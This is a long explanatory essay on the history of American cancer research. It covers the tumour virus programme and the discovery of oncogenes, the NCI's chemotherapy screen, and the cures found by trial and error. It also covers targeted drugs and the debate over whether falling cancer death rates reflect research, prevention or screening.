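Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, at the University of California, San Francisco, used that tool to investigate where the chicken virus got its cancer gene, now called *src*. Other researchers had found defective strains of the virus that lacked 10 to 20% of the normal genes and could still reproduce but could not cause tumours. Dominique Stehelin, a French researcher in the laboratory, made radioactive DNA copies of the complete virus and mixed them with genetic material from a defective strain. Copies of the genes that both strains shared stuck to the defective strain's material. He separated out the rest, which matched only the missing part, and after six months of work he had a probe for *src*.

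As a control, the team tested the probe on DNA from uninfected chickens, expecting no match, but it matched. It also matched DNA from quail, turkeys, ducks and emus, and later from other vertebrates. The group published the result in 1976 and concluded that the gene came from normal cells and that the virus had picked it up from a chicken. Huebner and Todaro were therefore right that healthy animals carry genes that can cause cancer, but wrong that the genes came from an inherited virus. Other laboratories soon found dozens more such genes, and drug developers later targeted some of them.

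Beeman's *Robert J. Huebner, M.D.* (2005) identifies who funded each step. Beeman had worked under Huebner as a young man and admired him, so his evidence is most convincing where it attributes less to the programme.

| Discovery | From the virus programme | From other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Oncogene theory (Huebner and Todaro, 1969) | Contracts with collaborating laboratories | National Cancer Institute staff posts |
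| Reverse transcriptase (Temin and Mizutani, 1970) | Nothing | An ordinary National Cancer Institute grant and a career award |
| Reverse transcriptase (Baltimore, 1970) | The mouse virus | Grants from the Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society |
| Origin of *src* (Stehelin, Bishop, Varmus and Peter Vogt, 1976) | A $200,000 contract with Bishop, begun in June 1971, and funds for Vogt | NIH and American Cancer Society grants, and a career award for Varmus |

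Grants therefore paid for the work on the enzyme. The *src* discovery had mixed funding, but the programme did not commission even this result. Bishop's contract was for studying how the viruses' copying enzymes help to make cells malignant, and he used it like a grant, following the question where it led. When Huebner retired in 1982, Bishop wrote that Huebner had provided "vital support at a crucial time". People are generous in retirement letters, but the dates fit, since the contract began within about a year of Varmus's arrival in San Francisco.

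### The viruses that do cause human cancer

Viruses cause roughly a tenth of human cancers worldwide. In a 1996 interview reprinted in The Cancer Letter, Baker said that institute staff, grantees and contractors had identified more than 200 viruses that cause cancer in animals, but that scientists had firmly established only two or three as causes of cancer in people.

Two of the most important cancer-causing viruses are hepatitis B, which can lead to liver cancer, and certain papillomaviruses, which cause cervical cancer. According to *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*, the German virologist Harald zur Hausen proposed the papillomavirus theory in 1976, and the two most dangerous types were identified in 1983. There are now vaccines against both viruses, so the planners of 1964 were right that vaccination could prevent some human cancers, though wrong about how many. Their programme did little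 to find the viruses responsible.

The hepatitis B virus and papillomavirus are DNA viruses, while Huebner's side of the programme had come to concentrate on RNA viruses. His early candidates were adenoviruses, which are DNA viruses that cause tumours in hamsters. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir by a contractor who surveyed cancer patients for signs of adenoviruses, reports that the results were negative and that the team moved on to retroviruses, which are RNA viruses. The programme never abandoned DNA viruses, and it supported important work on the Epstein-Barr virus, which is found in Burkitt's lymphoma. But the link between hepatitis B and liver cancer came from studies of infected populations in places such as Taiwan.

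Scheffler describes a meeting that Upton called in 1978, where Baltimore argued about a hepatitis B vaccine with Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the virus. In Scheffler's paraphrase, Baltimore thought the vaccine premature because nobody understood how the infection caused cancer, and Blumberg replied that doctors developed vaccines without such knowledge all the time. Baltimore then said that even preventing every case of liver cancer in Africa would not meet the institute's duty to Americans. The institute had spent fourteen years looking for a cancer that a vaccine could prevent, yet Baltimore opposed this vaccine partly because too few of the cancer's victims were American.

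The case that the programme contributed indirectly to the papillomavirus vaccine is stronger. Douglas Lowy, who developed the vaccine at the institute with John Schiller, had studied mouse leukaemia viruses at the NIH in the early 1970s with Wallace Rowe, a close colleague of Huebner. This was his training in tumour virus research, though Rowe's laboratory belonged to a different institute.

### HIV and biotechnology

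When the programme ended, most of its researchers gave up on human retroviruses. Robert Gallo, who ran a laboratory at the cancer institute, kept looking even after one of his candidates proved to be a contaminant from a monkey or ape. His group learned to keep human T cells, a type of immune cell, growing in culture, and searched them for reverse transcriptase, a sign of a retrovirus. In 1980 they isolated the first human retrovirus, which causes a rare leukaemia. A few years later Gallo was one of the discoverers of HIV, along with a French team. The first AIDS drugs worked by blocking reverse transcriptase.

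Baker quotes the geneticist Stephen O'Brien as saying in 1999 that the money for the virus programme "did empower us" to recognise AIDS as a viral disease. Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, traced knowledge of AIDS to research on viruses, genes and cancer. Fauci's claim is safer because it covers the whole field, not just the programme. Grants funded the discovery of the crucial enzyme, and Gallo worked in the National Cancer Institute's own laboratories, so the programme contributed mainly viruses, techniques and trained people. Even so, AIDS patients benefited because research on retroviruses had been funded before anyone knew that one was infecting people.

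Biotechnology also drew on tumour viruses. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, studied one called SV40 because it can carry genes into mammalian cells. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he proposed a method of joining DNA from different sources when he applied to the American Cancer Society for a grant in 1970. A charity's grant scheme therefore helped bring about one of the founding steps of genetic engineering. Baker's claim that the programme "laid the groundwork" for molecular biology goes too far, since biologists had worked out the structure of DNA and the genetic code by the mid-1960s. He is more convincing on laboratory supplies, since many materials that laboratories now buy from catalogues were first made with the programme's money.

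### Failure or groundwork?

James Watson's opinion is often useful to the programme's defenders because he had criticised the war on cancer so harshly. In 1982 he told Vincent DeVita, then the institute's director, that the public had an "unfair" belief that the tumour virus programme had failed. Researchers were finding human counterparts of the viral oncogenes, and he thought the institute should point out how well it had used public money. His change of view was smaller than it looks, because his earlier attacks were on the cancer bill and the national plan, and his own laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor worked on tumour viruses. But he changed his verdict in response to a result, so it carries more weight than a manager's defence of his own programme.

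Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, argue that the virus programme's planning and its network of contract laboratories led directly to the idea that normal cells contain oncogenes, which overturned the programme's premise. Historians have usually treated the discovery of these oncogenes as a break with the programme. The funding of Bishop and Vogt supports Scheffler and Aviles's argument, but Temin's grant counts against it, since nobody could have made the probe without his enzyme.

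Zinder's committee was "quite sure" that the same money would have achieved much more if more laboratories had competed for it. Nobody can check this, and it assumes that the money would still have been available. Before 1971 it probably would not have been, because Congress paid extra for cancer virology when officials said that viruses might cause human cancer and vaccines might prevent it. After 1971 the institute had ample new money, so it could have funded virologists through open competition and used contracts only to buy their supplies, roughly as the committee recommended. The case for the programme is therefore strongest in its early years, when its mistaken promise of a vaccine attracted money to a neglected field.

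## Can treatments be found before the disease is understood?

Doctors gave digitalis for failing hearts and aspirin for pain long before anyone knew how either drug worked. In 1970 Sidney Farber cited both drugs, along with vaccination, in testimony to Congress and said, "We cannot wait for full understanding." *When Cancer Was Conquerable* (Constantin, 2018) quotes his testimony and argues that cancer research did best when doctors followed his advice.

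Farber was defending empirical treatments, which people find by trying things and measuring the results, without knowing why they work. The National Cancer Institute had been looking for them since 1955. The search led to cures for a few cancers but little progress against the common ones.

### The mouse screen

The search for cancer drugs grew out of research on chemical weapons. In 1943 two Yale pharmacologists, Alfred Gilman and Louis Goodman, saw nitrogen mustard shrink lymph tumours in mice, and persuaded a surgeon to try it on a patient whose lymphoma was blocking the airway. The tumour shrank. *A History of Cancer Chemotherapy* (DeVita and Chu, 2008) describes the excitement when the result became public in 1946, and the gloom when such remissions turned out to be brief.

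In 1952 the institute's advisers concluded that scientists knew too little to design a national drug programme, and an American Cancer Society committee agreed in 1954. Mary Lasker disagreed, and at her urging the Senate provided $5 million in 1955 for a Cancer Chemotherapy National Service Center. The centre bought mice and tests through contracts, which the NIH had never used before. Many academic scientists would have preferred to spend the money on investigator-initiated research.

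The planners copied the wartime search for malaria drugs, in which researchers tested thousands of chemicals on infected birds and found chloroquine. For cancer, they used mice with a leukaemia called L1210. Kohn, a pharmacologist who joined the institute in 1957, describes the procedure in *Anticancer drug discovery and development at the National Cancer Institute (NCI)*. Technicians implanted leukaemia cells, waited a few days and injected groups of ten mice with different doses of a compound. Untreated mice died after about ten days. Mice given an active compound lived longer as the dose rose, until the compound began to poison them. A compound passed if its best dose lengthened survival by more than 40%. Cyclophosphamide, which is related to nitrogen mustard and which doctors still use, kept mice alive for 29 days.

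By 1974 the programme cost $68 million a year and tested more than 40,000 compounds annually. The National Cancer Institute's *Mouse L1210 leukemia model* lists 21 cancer drugs that regulators approved between 1955 and 1975, 20 of them with the programme's help. Vincent DeVita, who later directed the institute, credits the programme with every cancer drug up to 1990 because it tested, developed or produced them all, regardless of who discovered them. Kohn, who sat for about ten years on the committee that decided which compounds moved forward, recalls at most one or two new kinds of effective drug that the screen detected first. DeVita and Kohn can both be right, since the programme was much better at testing and supplying drugs than at discovering them.

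### Cures by trial

Min Chiu Li, a doctor at the institute's hospital, was the first to cure a cancer with drugs. He gave methotrexate to women with choriocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the placenta. The tumour releases a hormone that doctors can measure in urine, and Li kept treating women after they looked well, until the hormone had also disappeared. His superiors thought he was poisoning the women needlessly and dismissed him. The institute presented his first two patients to its doctors at a meeting on "the spontaneous regression of cancer".

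Childhood leukaemia, which had usually killed within months, took longer. In 1948 Farber produced temporary remissions with a drug that blocks the vitamin folic acid. He chose it because folic acid seemed to have made leukaemia grow faster in earlier patients. According to DeVita and Chu, that observation later proved spurious.

By 1960 single drugs were producing complete remissions in about a quarter of children with leukaemia, but these lasted only months. Howard Skipper, who worked with leukaemic mice in Alabama, offered an explanation. One surviving leukaemia cell was enough to kill a mouse, and a given dose of a drug killed a constant fraction of the cells, not a constant number. If a course of treatment kills 99.9% of a trillion cells, a billion remain, and the child may seem well. Doctors would therefore have to keep treating long after they could no longer detect the disease, and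 combine drugs so that one killed the cells another missed.

Emil Frei and Emil Freireich tried this at the institute's hospital. They combined four drugs in a scheme called VAMP. By Constantin's account, remission rates reached 60% by the end of the 1960s, and at least half of the remissions lasted for years. Freireich also gave the children fresh platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding, although the hospital's blood bank insisted they did not work. He later said that within five years this had eliminated bleeding as a cause of death in 90% of patients.

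At St. Jude hospital in Memphis, Donald Pinkel's group also treated the brain and spinal fluid, because leukaemia cells survived there out of reach of most drugs. *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII* (Omar, Basiouny and colleagues, 2022) reviews the 17 treatment plans the hospital developed between 1962 and 2017 in search of the most effective and least toxic one. In Britain, according to *Childhood leukaemia*, five-year survival for all types of the disease rose from 33% among children diagnosed in 1971–75 to 79% among those diagnosed in 1996–2000. For acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common type, *Late Effects of Therapy in Childhood Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia Survivors* puts survival above 90%.

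DeVita's group used the same approach against Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system. The advanced form was almost always fatal when they began in 1964. They picked four drugs that each shrank the tumours and had largely different side effects, so that patients could tolerate them together. Of the first 43 patients, 35 went into complete remission. *Systemic Therapy for Advanced-Stage Hodgkin Lymphoma* reports that 68% of those 35, or a little over half of everyone treated, were free of disease ten years later.

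The combination also left nearly all the men infertile and sometimes caused leukaemia, so doctors in Milan devised another. *Treatment Strategies in Advanced-Stage Hodgkin Lymphoma* describes a randomised trial of 361 patients in which 82% of those on the Milan drugs had a complete remission, compared with 67% of those on DeVita's. The doctors could tell which treatment was better, though they still did not know what had made the cells malignant.

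The cancer drug cisplatin came from an unrelated experiment on bacteria. In the early 1960s Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist at Michigan State University, wanted to know whether electric fields affect cell division, and passed a current through a chamber of bacteria. The bacteria stopped dividing and grew into long threads. The cause was platinum compounds that had formed at the electrodes, not the current. Rosenberg reasoned that the compounds might also stop tumour cells from dividing, and in 1969 he and his colleagues reported that they worked against tumours in mice.

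In 1974 Lawrence Einhorn of Indiana University began giving cisplatin with two older drugs to men whose testicular cancer had spread. About three-quarters of his first 47 patients had a complete remission. Roughly one in ten such men survived before cisplatin, and about four in five do now.

### Where the method failed

These cancers are all uncommon. Kohn writes that the mouse screen had almost no success against cancers of the lung, breast and colon. The National Cancer Institute attributes this to L1210 cells being uniform and fast-growing, whereas most human tumours are mixed and slow-growing. The mouse tests gave quick, clear results, but these held only for leukaemias and lymphomas.

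In 1975 the institute switched to testing compounds on human tumours, which its contractors grew in mice with weak immune systems. A full test now took 60 to 90 days, and the number tested fell from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. Infection devastated the mouse colony at least once. Kohn thinks the new screen yielded no truly new drug.

Around 1980 the institute tried growing cells from patients' tumours on plates and counting the colonies. Typically one cell in 10,000 grew, and many of the "colonies" were clumps present from the start. Kohn had voted against this method, so he was not a neutral observer, but doctors at the Mayo Clinic independently found the clumps. The staff carried on until about 1985, when a new manager, Michael Boyd, told them that the screen seemed to be failing and asked for their help. Several then agreed with him.

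Constantin blames the slowdown since the 1970s mainly on regulators and grant committees, which she says made trials expensive and researchers timid. These problems are real, but the drug programme struggled with the common tumours even when it had contracts, ample money and a short route to patients. This suggests that those tumours were harder to treat. Constantin allows that chemists may have found the easiest drugs first, and the screen's record fits that explanation better.

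Drugs did help somewhat against common tumours, particularly after surgery, when they could kill cells that had already spread. In a Milan trial that Gianni Bonadonna and his colleagues reported in 1976, breast cancer returned within about two years in 24% of the women who had surgery alone, but in only 5% of those who also took three drugs. The gain was much smaller in advanced lung cancer. Researchers who pooled the trials in 1995 found that chemotherapy with cisplatin added about six weeks to a typical patient's life, which doctors could not have noticed without randomised trials.

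High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer is the clearest case of a quick result that misled people. The idea followed from the leukaemia work. If more drug kills more cancer cells, an enormous dose might kill them all. Such a dose also destroys the bone marrow, which makes blood, so doctors removed some of the patient's marrow beforehand and returned it afterwards. In the 1980s they reported that tumours shrank in more women than with ordinary doses, and that the women treated this way outlived earlier patients. But doctors had chosen women fit enough for the treatment, often after their tumours had already responded to drugs. These women would probably have lived longer than other patients on any treatment.

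Insurers called the procedure experimental and refused to pay for it. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, who had died of breast cancer after her insurer refused to cover the treatment, and many insurers then agreed to cover it. Tens of thousands of American women had the treatment over the decade. Few joined randomised trials, because a woman who could get a transplant by asking had little reason to let a trial assign her treatment at random.

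In 1999 researchers presented five randomised trials of high-dose chemotherapy with stem cell transplants for breast cancer. Four showed no clear gain in survival. The fifth did, but Werner Bezwoda, who ran it in South Africa, admitted misconduct after American auditors examined his records. In 2000 Edward Stadtmauer and his colleagues published the main American trial in women whose cancer had spread, which randomly assigned 199 women to a transplant or ordinary chemotherapy. After three years 32% of the transplant group were alive, compared with 38% of the ordinary chemotherapy group. In 2011 Donald Berry and colleagues pooled 15 trials with about 6,200 patients who had earlier disease. High doses slightly delayed the cancer's return but did not significantly improve survival.

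### Treatments that waited for a mechanism

For several of the best-known treatments since the late 1990s, researchers first identified a cause or mechanism and then designed the treatment to act on it.

| Treatment | Finding behind it | First US approval | Result in a randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trastuzumab, for some breast cancers | Extra copies of the HER2 gene go with worse survival (1987) | 1998 | Median survival of 25 months with chemotherapy, against 20 on chemotherapy alone |
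| Imatinib, for chronic myeloid leukaemia | An abnormal chromosome in the cancer cells (1960) | 2001 | After 18 months, no sign of the abnormal chromosome in 76% of patients, against 15% on older drugs |
| Papillomavirus vaccine | The two most dangerous virus types (1983) | 2006 | 98% fewer precancerous growths from those types in women not already infected |
| Ipilimumab, for advanced melanoma | Blocking an immune "brake" makes mice reject tumours (1996) | 2011 | Median survival of 10 months, against 6 on an experimental vaccine |

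Imatinib took the longest. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an unusually small chromosome in the cells of patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Janet Rowley showed in 1973 that it had exchanged pieces with another chromosome. In the 1980s several laboratories found that the exchange fuses two genes, one of which biologists already knew from a mouse leukaemia virus. The fused gene makes an enzyme that constantly signals the cell to divide.

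Chemists at the company that became Novartis made compounds to block such enzymes, and Brian Druker, an oncologist in Oregon, found that one of them killed the leukaemia cells while largely sparing normal ones. In the first human trial, which began in 1998, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took an adequate dose. Regulators approved the drug less than three years after the trial began, but 41 years after the chromosome was discovered. Cancer grants supported much of the American work between the discovery and the approval, but the discovery itself came 11 years before the National Cancer Act.

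Trastuzumab blocks a cell-surface receptor that passes on growth signals and that about a quarter of breast cancers overproduce. Robert Weinberg's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the rat version of the receptor's gene in nerve tumours, and Dennis Slamon, of the University of California, Los Angeles, linked the gene to survival. The National Cancer Institute supported both. Slamon also relied on the cosmetics company Revlon, which gave about $2.4 million while Genentech, the drug's maker, hesitated. Of the four treatments, trastuzumab depended most on cancer funding provided after the Act.

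German funders paid for zur Hausen's work on papillomaviruses, which provided the key discovery behind the vaccine. The vaccine's designers at the National Cancer Institute and elsewhere had to know which types to target and that the virus's shell protein assembles itself into harmless empty particles. They did not need to know how the virus turns a cell malignant, although biologists had worked out much of that by then. A vaccine can therefore require much less understanding of the disease than a drug like imatinib does.

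Checkpoint drugs, such as ipilimumab, act on the immune system. T cells can kill tumour cells, but they carry molecules that restrain their activity. French researchers identified one of these molecules, CTLA-4, in 1987 without knowing what it did. James Allison, an immunologist at Berkeley, was studying what switches T cells on, and his group was among those that recognised CTLA-4 as a brake. Tasuku Honjo's laboratory in Kyoto found another brake, PD-1, in 1992 while looking for genes involved in cell death. Allison held cancer institute grants, and Honjo worked mainly on Japanese public money. According to *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, another group later traced ipilimumab to 433 key publications over 46 years.

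Memorial Sloan Kettering says that a third of cancer patients now receive immunotherapy and that metastatic melanoma is curable in more than half of cases. The second figure is optimistic, since 43% of patients in a trial combining two checkpoint drugs were alive after ten years. But before these drugs, most patients with metastatic melanoma died within a year. The centre also credits the Act with funding the tools behind such advances. This is partly true, but it leaves out the French, German and Japanese work.

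### Counting the contribution of basic research

These examples cannot show how often treatments rest on basic research. Two doctors, the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps, tried to measure it. A 1967 Defense Department study had concluded that research with a specific aim did far more to improve technology than research without one. President Lyndon Johnson made a similar case for medicine, saying the time had come "to zero in on the targets". Comroe and Dripps thought this was wrong.

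In a study published in 1976, Comroe and Dripps asked doctors to choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous thirty years, such as open-heart surgery. With the help of consultants, they then listed the knowledge that each advance had required and picked out 529 key papers from thousands of candidates. Of these papers, 41% came from work that had no clinical aim at the time, and 62% counted as basic research. The second figure is higher because they counted any search for a mechanism as basic, even if the scientist had a disease in mind.

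Greek and Greek (2010) collect the criticisms in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* They oppose using animals in basic research, so they have a reason to look for faults, but some of the faults are serious. By some estimates, about half the people surveyed were themselves basic scientists. The list of advances left out the discovery that smoking causes heart and lung disease, which a *British Medical Journal* editor considered more useful to most doctors than anything on the list.

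In *Basic research and health* (2003), Grant, Green and Mason applied a more systematic method to five advances in the intensive care of newborn babies. They classed only 2% to 21% of the underlying research as basic, and judged the original study neither repeatable nor reliable. The gap between the two studies' figures must come partly from differences in field and definition, so neither set of figures can be generalized to all of medicine.

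Comroe and Dripps also started with successes and worked backwards, so their method missed basic research that led nowhere. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* cites a study that worked forwards from 101 papers published in leading basic science journals in 1979–83, each of which promised an important treatment or means of prevention. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in randomised trials, five were licensed and one was in wide use. Imatinib took longer than twenty years, but most of these technologies had not even reached a randomised trial.

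The best-known argument for waiting came from Lewis Thomas, who had led the committee that criticised the institute's five-year plan. In 1971 he used the term "halfway technology" for treatments that make up for the effects of a disease doctors cannot stop, such as the iron lung, which breathed for patients whom polio had paralysed. He thought such treatments were costly and that doctors would need them until someone understood the disease. A "definitive" technology, such as the polio vaccine, would then replace them cheaply and simply.

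Maxwell (1986) disputes the example in *The Iron Lung*. Of 500 patients who needed breathing support at a Los Angeles hospital, only 13% still needed it two years later, and the machine led to the ventilators of modern intensive care. Thomas conceded that the iron lung had saved lives, but in *Response to James H. Maxwell's Essay, "The Iron Lung"* (1986) he still held that pure trial and error had produced few useful discoveries in medicine. He listed digitalis, quinine and cowpox vaccination, and called this "a very short list".

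Two of Thomas's three examples are also on the list Farber gave Congress to show how common such discoveries were. By 1986 Thomas could have added the cures for childhood leukaemia and Hodgkin's disease, which his own cancer centre had helped to develop. His categories also fit cancer badly. Imatinib is based on a thorough understanding of its target, yet it looks like a halfway technology because it is expensive and many patients take it for life. Children with leukaemia take drug combinations that doctors found largely by trial, finish treatment after two or three years, and are usually cured.

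### What trial and error needs

In each of the successes, doctors could tell quickly, clearly and reliably whether a treatment was working, which Thomas's distinction misses. They could count leukaemia cells in a child's blood and bone marrow within weeks of a new treatment. Untreated children died so soon that even a few survivors after several years were strong evidence, without a control group. Li could track the hormone, and doctors can track substances released by many testicular cancers in the same way. Advanced Hodgkin's disease had been so deadly that 35 complete remissions in 43 patients could not have been luck.

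In most solid tumours, doctors had to choose between a fast measure of a treatment's effect and a reliable one. They could see within weeks whether a tumour had shrunk, but women whose breast tumours shrank after a transplant did not live longer as a result. Counting deaths in a randomised trial was reliable but took years. Comroe, despite his faith in research, mocked "the great god Randomization" because trials needed so much money and so many patients. The transplant trials used a lot of both, but nothing smaller would have shown whether transplants prolonged life.

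A good signal of whether a treatment works is necessary but not enough. Pancreatic cancer usually kills within a year, so doctors learn quickly whether a treatment has worked, yet after decades of trials only about one patient in eight survives for five years. Leukaemia doctors also had the advantage of starting with several drugs that worked a little, which they could improve on.

Understanding a disease can also make it easier to tell whether a treatment works. The abnormal chromosome gave Druker a target for his drug and a way to count the cancer cells that remained. Slamon's trial admitted only women whose tumours made too much HER2. If it had admitted everyone, about three-quarters would have had tumours the drug was not designed to treat, and the trial might well have missed the benefit to the rest.

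## How much of the fall in cancer deaths is due to research?

Nobody could test the National Cancer Act in a randomised trial, as they would a drug, because it applied to the whole country and left no control group. The next best method is to track US cancer deaths, work out why they changed, and estimate how much of the change came from research the Act funded.

### The death rate since 1971

The number of cancer deaths is a poor measure of progress, because the population has grown and aged and cancer mostly kills older people. Statisticians therefore use the age-adjusted death rate. They calculate deaths per 100,000 people in each age group, then average these rates using a fixed mix of ages, usually that of the American population in 2000, so that ageing doesn't distort the trend.

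| Year | Cancer deaths (rounded) | Age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 340,000 | about 199 |
| 1980 | 420,000 | 207 |
| 1991 (peak) | 510,000 | 215 |
| 2016 | 600,000 | 156 |
| 2023 | 610,000 | 141 |

The latest rate comes from *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues), the American Cancer Society's annual report. The 1980 rate comes from the National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2016*, and the 1991 and 2016 rates come from The ASCO Post's *27% Drop in Overall U.S. Cancer Mortality Rate From 1991 to 2016*.

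The cancer death rate has fallen 34% since its peak in 1991, and Siegel and colleagues estimate that this fall had prevented 4.8 million deaths by 2023. They applied the peak death rates for each age and sex to the population of every later year, then subtracted the deaths that actually occurred. The estimate therefore assumes that death rates would otherwise have stayed at their peak. The fall is smaller when measured from the Act, because the rate rose by about 8% over the first twenty years. By 2023 it was 29% below its 1971 level.

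Changes in smoking explain much of both the rise and the fall in cancer deaths. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. American men took up cigarettes earlier than women and gave them up earlier, so their death rate from lung cancer peaked in 1990 and has since fallen by 62%. The rate among women peaked in 2002 and has since fallen by 38%. This is one reason two-thirds of the 4.8 million prevented deaths were among men.

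### Why survival figures mislead

The Senate panel stated its 1970 promise in terms of five-year survival, which people still often cite to show progress. The rate rose from 49% for Americans diagnosed in the mid-1970s to 70% for those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. These are relative survival rates, which compare patients with people of the same age and sex in the general population to adjust for deaths from other causes. Rebecca Siegel, the report's lead author, called the improvement a "stunning victory" and largely the result of decades of research, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But she and her colleagues write in the report that death rates are a better indicator of progress.

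Earlier diagnosis can raise survival rates without anyone living longer. Suppose a cancer always kills ten years after it starts. If doctors find it in year seven, every patient dies three years later, and five-year survival is 0%. If a new scan lets them find it in year two, every patient lives for another eight years, and five-year survival is 100%. Each patient still dies on the same day, but knows about the disease for five years longer. Epidemiologists call this effect lead-time bias.

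Overdiagnosis, the discovery of growths that would never have caused harm, distorts survival rates in a different way. Suppose doctors find 100 people with dangerous tumours each year, and 80 of them die within five years, so survival is 20%. A more sensitive test then finds the same 100 people and another 100 whose growths are harmless. Eighty people still die, but now out of 200, so survival rises to 60%. The death rate for the whole population has not changed, and some of the extra 100 people may have had surgery they did not need.

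Both effects are common. In trials of lung cancer screening before 1986, doctors found more tumours in the screened group, found them earlier and reported much higher survival, but overall mortality changed little. The reported incidence of prostate cancer doubled between 1974 and 1990, largely because doctors tested more men, while deaths hardly changed. Five-year survival from the disease rose from 68% to 97% between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s.

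Even for pancreatic cancer, the five-year survival rate has risen from 4% to 13% since the mid-1990s, partly because more cases are now a slow-growing type of tumour that doctors often find by accident while scanning for something else. This type has gone from 4% of cases to 10%, and 72% of patients with it survive for five years, compared with 8% of those with the usual type. At today's survival rates, this change in the mix accounts for nearly four points of the nine-point rise.

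Survival figures are more informative where detection has changed little and treatment has changed a lot. Five-year survival for chronic myeloid leukaemia rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70%, mainly because of imatinib and similar drugs. But for most common cancers, a critic can fairly ask whether deaths fell too.

### The argument that the war was being lost

*Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986) found that the age-adjusted death rate from cancer had risen by 8.7% between 1962 and 1982. John Bailar was a biostatistician who had worked at the National Cancer Institute, and Elaine Smith was an epidemiologist. They concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer" and called 35 years of work on treatment "a qualified failure". They wanted to move money from treatment to prevention.

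Colleagues had told Bailar and Smith to leave out lung cancer because its rise hid gains against other cancers. Without it, the cancer death rate had fallen 13% since 1950 instead of rising 8%. But Bailar and Smith thought anyone who left out lung cancer should also leave out stomach and cervical cancer, which had declined for reasons that had little to do with treatment. Without all three, the rate was 130.1 deaths per 100,000 people in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980.

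Vincent DeVita, then the institute's director, and David Korn of Stanford replied that many of the people who died in 1982 had fallen ill between 1972 and 1975, before the Act's money could have helped them. Bailar and Smith answered that most cancer deaths come within two or three years of diagnosis, so a large improvement in treatment by 1981 would have shown up in the 1983 data. But new treatments also take years to reach ordinary patients. Ezra Greenspan, a New York oncologist, wrote that doctors began giving drugs after breast cancer surgery in the mid-1970s but did not do so widely until the 1980s. Deaths from breast cancer peaked in 1989 and have since fallen by 44%. DeVita and Korn were right about the delay, at least for breast cancer, though those deaths had not yet started to fall when they made the argument in 1986.

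Other critics objected to combining all ages in one number. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, compared 1950 with 1980 and found that cancer death rates had fallen in every age group from 30 to 49 and risen in every older one. The rate fell from 25.1 to 17.3 per 100,000 at ages 30 to 34 and rose from 597.6 to 722.7 at ages 65 to 69. They suspected that part of the rise reflected more accurate death certificates for old people. Bailar and Smith pointed out that the fall at ages 30 to 34 was large only as a percentage, since 8 fewer deaths per 100,000 in that group could not offset 125 more among people in their late sixties.

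A child cured of leukaemia gains perhaps seventy years of life, but counts in the death rate as one death prevented. R. P. Wise, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, proposed counting the years of life lost before age 65 instead. On that measure, the toll of cancer fell by 4.1% between 1979 and 1984. Bailar and Smith objected that it treats some lives as worth less than others and ignores deaths after 65. This disagreement is partly about values, so better data would not settle it.

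The advice to shift money to prevention also met resistance. David Mann, a doctor in Massachusetts, noted that even if lung cancer was the best example of the failure of treatment, it was also the best example of the failure of prevention, because doctors had known how to prevent it for 22 years. Jan van Eys, who treated children with cancer in Houston, argued that treatment could advance by trial and error but prevention could not, because "one has to understand in order to prevent." Smoking is a counterexample, since people could lower their risk of lung cancer by quitting long before anyone knew how smoke damages genes. He was closer to right about cancers with no known cause, which were the majority.

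In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Gornik (1997) extended the analysis to 1994. The death rate that year was 6% higher than in 1970, though it had fallen by 1% since 1991. They credited treatment with the whole improvement among children, whose death rates had halved, but only 1,699 of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993 were under 15. They saw "little reason to change" the 1986 conclusion. They also admitted that nobody yet knew how to prevent most cancers, and that prevention research might prove as disappointing as treatment research.

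Bailar suggested to one interviewer that two-thirds of the institute's budget should go to prevention. When The Cancer Letter asked how he had arrived at the figure, he called it a "rubber number".

Bailar's forecasts were partly right. In 1997 he and Gornik predicted that deaths would keep falling because Americans were smoking less, and deaths did keep falling. But in 1986 he and Smith had listed molecular biology among the enthusiasms that might not live up to expectations, and in 1997 he was still sceptical of treatments based on it. Two such treatments, trastuzumab and imatinib, reached patients within the next four years. Albert Braverman, a Brooklyn oncologist, had objected in 1986 that the work on oncogenes differed from earlier fads because it had produced the first specific data on what goes wrong inside a cancer cell. He was right, though it took about fifteen years for patients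 to benefit.

### Dividing the credit

The most detailed attempt to divide the credit is *Estimation of cancer deaths averted from prevention, screening, and treatment efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024). Katrina Goddard works at the National Cancer Institute, so the study is partly the institute's assessment of its own field. The study uses existing computer models that simulate how Americans develop, detect and die of breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer.

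According to the health magazine POZ, the researchers ran four scenarios. The first had no advances in prevention, screening or treatment after 1975. The second had only the advances in prevention and screening, the third only those in treatment, and the fourth all of them. Comparing them gives an estimate of how many deaths each kind of advance prevented.

| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | Share due to prevention or screening | Share due to treatment |
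|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% (almost all from less smoking) | 2% |
| Breast | 1.03 million | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 0.94 million | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 0.16 million | 100% | 0% |
| All five | 5.94 million | 80% | 20% |

The total for five cancers exceeds the American Cancer Society's 4.8 million for all cancers because the two estimates use different comparisons. The Society assumes death rates stayed at their peak, while Goddard's team starts earlier and assumes nothing improved after 1975.

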